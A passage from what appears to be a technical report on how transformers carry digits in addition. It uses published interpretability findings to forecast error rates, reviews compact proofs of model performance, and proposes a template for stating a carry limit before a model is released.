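When Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that contained the feature, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. A map of those dimensions explained the small drop by showing that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The search had combined the two directions, so swapping the carry information pushed the answer up or down, even though the model itself may never connect them. The same method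 could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct addition procedure would do.

As Sutter and colleagues recognise, the small drop in accuracy is not conclusive by itself, because other parts of the network may take over when one is missing. The arrangement of the directions is stronger evidence. In a comparison with subject-verb agreement, a feature the model does use, both directions could line up.

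Dalton used the same kind of search on written addition steps in Olmo 3, changing the carry into a column while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed. The comparison is well matched, but the prompt states the incoming carry, so it tests how the model uses a carry it can read, not how it resolves a chain. Any feature found this way also needs the checks that Sutter and colleagues applied. One of the simplest is to run the search on a false rule, such as a carry that adds 7 to the answer. If the search finds the false rule as easily as the real carry, finding the real carry is not evidence of how the model adds.

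## Stating a carry limit before a model is released

Once researchers know how a model carries, they can predict which sums it will get wrong before users run into them. A developer can identify the sums on which the mechanism must fail, calculate how often they will come up in use, state what result would prove the prediction wrong, and then test the model on those sums. Two published mechanisms are specific enough to try this on.

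### A one-layer adder

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers and writes the leading digit first. For each middle digit of the answer, one head reads the digit's own column and supplies the last digit of its sum. Another reads the next column to the right and determines whether it generates, propagates or kills a carry. The third reads the column to the right of that and determines only whether it generates a carry. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of these outputs, and the feed-forward block seems to work as a table that turns each one into an answer digit. Quirke and Barez tested the heads by ablation but did not test the table. Ablating the head that adds the digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of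 the others raised it only to 0.08.

A network built like this can't detect a carry that starts three or more columns below the digit it is writing. It can compute 45 + 55 = 100, which has a chain of length 1, but not 445 + 555 = 1000, which has a chain of length 2. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then found it by experiment. A second model, with different starting weights, a different optimizer and a slightly different answer format, had the same weakness.

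How often should it fail? The calculation here is original. In a five-digit sum, a generate column with two propagate columns above it can start in the units, tens or hundreds. Each of these three placements has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. Five columns don't have room for two such chains, so the probabilities simply add up:

3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0135, or 1.35 percent.

Quirke and colleagues later reproduced the model and reported 99 percent accuracy. More precisely, the reproduced model got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26 percent. If the questions were uniformly random, the forecast was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

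The match also helps to rule out a simpler mechanism, in which a column sends out a carry only if its own digits sum to 10 or more. These are the answers each rule would give:

| | Correct answer | Two columns down | One column down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 55 | 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |
| 37265 + 62735 | 100000 | 099000 | 099900 |
| Random five-digit sums wrong | | 1.35% | 17.4% |

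The measured error rate clearly favours the two-column rule. But Quirke and colleagues report that the model answers 0901 to 555 + 446, which is what the one-column rule would produce. Under the published mechanism the hundreds digit should be right, because the carry into it depends only on the two columns below. The model would get this sum wrong under either rule, but anyone relying on the mechanism should rerun the sum and find out why the hundreds digit is wrong.

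### Where the forecast is weaker than it looks

The gap between 1.35 and 1.26 percent is too large to be chance, since a million random sums should contain about 13,500 of these chains, give or take a few hundred. The model must have got at least about 880 of them right. "Fails on every chain of length 2 or more" is therefore slightly too strong, but "fails on more than nine in ten" fits the data.

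The exceptions may come from the top digits. Quirke and Barez found that the model uses a different method for the first two digits of the answer, with more of its attention heads' capacity, but they did not work out the details. A chain that starts in the units causes its first error in a digit that they explained, while chains in the other two placements cause theirs in the top two digits. The explained mechanism therefore accounts for a failure rate of only 0.45 percent, and the rest of the forecast assumes that the top digits fail in the same way. The measured rate suggests that they mostly do. If all the errors came from these chains, at least nine in ten of the chains that affect only the top digits must have failed.

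For ten-digit numbers, the same chain can occur in eight places, so the forecast is 8 × 0.0045 = 3.6 percent, and for fifteen digits it is about 5.7 percent. Quirke and Barez trained one-layer models of both sizes and found the same attention pattern in them. They published the training loss but not the accuracy, so these two forecasts are still untested.

Quirke and Barez suggested that more training data or a change of architecture might remove the weakness. Quirke and colleagues then found that adding more sums with long carries sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Neither using four or five attention heads in the single layer nor spelling out "equals" to give the model extra positions before its first answer digit helped. Two layers with two heads each also failed. The smallest network that worked had two layers with three heads each, and one five-digit model of that shape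 made no mistakes in a million questions. About 45 random sums in a million have the longest chain that five digits allow, so this model's failure rate on those is probably below 7 percent.

In principle, a place-value comparison over five columns needs only one layer, so the repair doesn't prove that one layer can never be enough. The method that the model learned in training failed, and the limit applies to that method.

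An error rate can't identify a mechanism by itself, either. A two-layer, 14-digit model from the same family got 199 questions in a million wrong. A model that failed on every chain of length 4 or more would get about 450 wrong, and one that failed only on chains of length 5 or more would get about 40 wrong. The observed figure fits neither, so the developer would have to look at the failed sums.

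### Models that look one column ahead

The second forecast concerns general language models. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues use a one-column lookahead rule, under which a model guesses the carry whenever the next column leaves it undecided. They extend this rule to sums of more than two numbers.

In these longer sums, the digits in a column more often leave its carry ambiguous, because the incoming carry can be larger. Adding four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3, so a column whose digits sum to 27, 28 or 29 could produce a carry of 2 or 3. Sums of 7 to 9 and 17 to 19 are ambiguous in the same way. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28 and the units carry 2, so the carry into the hundreds is 3. A model that looks only at the tens digits can't tell whether that carry is 2 or 3.

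The researchers tested this on 5,000 sums for each number of operands from 2 to 11, using three-digit operands between 100 and 899. Their predictions again treat all column sums as equally likely. With uniformly random digits, the last digit of a column sum is itself uniform, so for up to ten operands the model has to guess in (*k* − 1)/10 of cases, where *k* is the number of operands. If it guesses by tossing a coin, its accuracy is 1 − (*k* − 1)/20. The table compares both predictions with accuracy on the hundreds digit, when the models saw no worked example first:

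| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |

The predicted general trend holds for sums of up to about five numbers, but the models do much worse than predicted on longer sums. Baeumel and colleagues suspect the models saw few sums this long in training.

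But limited lookahead can't be the main reason for the decline. No carry ever enters the units column, yet when adding four numbers, Mistral got the units digit right only 64.0 percent of the time and Gemma 58.3 percent. In at least 15 percent of Mistral's answers, the hundreds digit was right and the units digit was wrong.

The predicted accuracy also depends more on the coin-toss assumption than on the limited lookahead. A model that saw only the next column could still pick the likeliest carry. With four numbers, a column sum of 27 needs an incoming carry of 3 to reach 30, but random units digits produce that carry only 2.1 percent of the time, so the model should nearly always assume a smaller one. By this report's own calculation, guessing this way would give an accuracy of about 95 percent with four numbers, compared with 85 percent for coin tosses. One-column lookahead alone therefore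 doesn't limit accuracy to the levels in the table.

### A sharper test of the same claim

Baeumel and colleagues also built five sets of 100 two-number sums. In three of them, the tens digits alone determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. In the other two, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits. One set has a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) and the other does not (256 + 142 = 398).

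| Accuracy on the hundreds digit | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tens column settles the carry | 100% | 99–100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry arrives | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry arrives | 71% | 86% |

The errors fall where the hypothesis predicts, but the scores are too high for its strict version. A model that uses only the tens column can't tell the last two sets apart. If it adds a carry 30 percent of the time, it will score 30 percent on one set and 70 percent on the other. However often it adds a carry, the two scores should total about 100 percent, provided the tens and hundreds digits are similar in both sets. Mistral's scores total 148 percent and Gemma's total 167 percent. If each model sometimes finds the true carry and otherwise guesses, Mistral finds it in about half of these cases and Gemma in about two-thirds.

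Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, got both hard sets completely right. To make a carry cross between tokens, the researchers used six-digit sums such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016, where the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and lands in the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply, so three-digit tokens had only moved the weak point to the boundary between tokens.

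Most of this evidence is behavioural. The internal evidence in the first version of the paper came from linear probes, which recovered the answer's units digit less than 24 percent of the time while Mistral and Gemma were generating the hundreds digit. This suggests the models hadn't yet computed the units digit, but they could still have computed whether the units column would produce a carry, which takes only one bit. A later version by Baeumel and colleagues adds an intervention on a circuit that supplies the carry from the next column. This is direct evidence of one-column lookahead, but it can't rule out another route for carries from further away.

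The later version also calls the heuristic an upper bound on performance, regardless of model size, but its own results contradict this. Gemma 2 9B got the first digit right 98.8 percent of the time without a worked example and 99.2 percent with one, above the bound of 97.4 percent. A developer could defend the claim that these models often miss carries from two columns away, but not that they are unable to compute them.

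### What a forecast can support

A forecast is most useful when a model scores well on average but almost always fails on a particular kind of input. The one-layer adder gets about 99 percent of random sums right, but its mechanism fails whenever the total is a multiple of 1,000, unless both numbers end in 0. In 37265 + 21735 = 59000, for example, the units sum to 10 and the tens and hundreds each sum to 9. A bookkeeper checking that pairs of payments add up to round totals would therefore see mostly wrong answers. The 1.35 percent figure applies only to uniformly random digits, so a developer should recalculate it for the sums users are likely to enter.

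Finding one mechanism doesn't rule out others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that a few attention heads in a model's middle layers control the carry, and that different heads handle carries of different lengths. An auditor who found only the head for short carries would put the limit too low. It is safer to use the mechanism to choose test cases, then run the tests to check whether the limit is real.

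The limit also depends on how the model is run. If the one-layer adder were retrained to write the units digit first and read its own answer, its two columns of lookahead would be more than enough. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of its errors when it could execute code. In other kinds of mathematics, He and colleagues found that erasing open models' written reasoning lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition and school-level problems. They also proved that running a model any fixed number of times is still a constant-depth computation. A release statement should therefore specify whether the system can write more steps for longer inputs, since a second attempt at the answer is not equivalent.

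A carry limit applies only to the weights it was measured on. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models or targeted training would extend the lookahead. Training on more hard examples did not fix the one-layer adder, but it is a standard part of training the accurate two-layer adders. If a developer fine-tunes a model after measuring its limit, the old measurement no longer applies.

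### Proofs built from mechanisms

A developer can prove that a model fails by running it on one sum that it gets wrong. For the one-layer adder, the developer could even run all of the about 135 million five-digit sums with a chain of length 2 or more. Proving that a model doesn't fail is much harder, because there are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit strings, far too many to check one by one.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use knowledge of a model's mechanism to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number contributes most to the output.

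There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The shorter proofs instead use the model's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. Where the researchers' explanation doesn't account for part of the model, the calculation assumes that part reduces accuracy as much as possible.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
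| Check each path through the model separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a model of this kind that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on mixtures of them. The third proof needs nearly the whole explanation, yet its guarantee is far below the true accuracy. Across the models, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation matched the weights more closely. The method is therefore a demanding test of an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for that purpose.

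The main obstacle is the assumption that small errors combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues made this assumption when they simplified three of the model's matrices separately, and the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In an adder with several layers and feed-forward blocks, such errors could build up in many more places.

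An average guarantee would also establish little about long carries. Even if a ten-digit adder were proven right on at least 95.3 percent of random sums, it could still fail on every chain of length 2 or more, since only 3.6 percent of sums contain one. The method works for other input distributions, so the developer could instead prove a guarantee for sums constructed to have long chains. Understanding the mechanism could make that proof much shorter. If the developer could show that each carry depends only on the column states, ten columns would leave just 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns to check, but showing this would be the hard part.

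Later work has extended the method, but not to carries. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine operations such as shuffles. Its explanation led to shorter proofs with tighter guarantees than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that it describes the networks better. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a feed-forward block, a component that the models of Gross and colleagues lacked. Its networks do modular addition, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock, so there is no chain of carries to resolve.

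In all this work, people had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate these proofs with a *crosscoder*, a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations in every layer as a sum of a few features. The method gives useful bounds for single feed-forward layers, but its errors are still too large for it to guarantee anything about a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories.

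### Has a developer done this?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have derived a capability limit from a released model's internal mechanism and published it. Quirke and Barez come closest in method. They identified a case in which their model was unsafe to use and explained why, but it was a one-layer research model. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to frontier models. The study by Bie and colleagues comes from a developer, Google, and describes the errors of several Google models in useful detail, but it relies only on the models' answers.

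Stating a limit before release is much easier for small adders than for most other models, because every answer is computable, the hard inputs are known, and the probability of each is simple to calculate. A developer would have none of these advantages for most capabilities of a language model.

### A template

A release statement can be short, as long as it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The developer should write it before running the test, so that nobody can adjust the mechanism afterwards to fit the result. Here it is for the reproduced one-layer adder, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

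| Entry | One-layer, five-digit adder |
|---|---|
| Model | One layer, three heads, 30,000 training steps, random seed 372001 |
| Conditions | Two five-digit numbers in ordinary notation; most likely token at each step; no written steps or calculator |
| Limit | Wrong on at least 90% of sums with a carry chain of length 2 or more |
| Mechanism | Each middle digit of the answer depends on its own column and the two below |
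| Evidence for it | Attention patterns and ablation; the method for the top two digits is unknown |
| How often it matters | 1.35% of random sums; nearly all sums with a total that is a multiple of 1,000, unless both numbers end in 0 |
| Test | 500 random sums with such a chain, 500 twins in which the carry never starts, and 1,000 other sums with no chain longer than 1 |
| Result that would refute it | More than 65 of the 500 chain sums right, or more than 1% of the remaining 1,500 wrong |
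| Result so far | 12,621 errors in a million questions, against a forecast of 13,500 |
| Not covered | Longer numbers, units-first answers, and systems that can write steps or use a calculator |
| Valid until | Any change to the weights, number format or prompt |

The threshold of 65 allows for luck. If the model's true success rate on chain sums were exactly 10 percent, it would get more than 65 of the 500 right less than 2 percent of the time. The twins and the other sums test the rest of the claim, that the model's errors come from long carries and not from a general weakness at addition.
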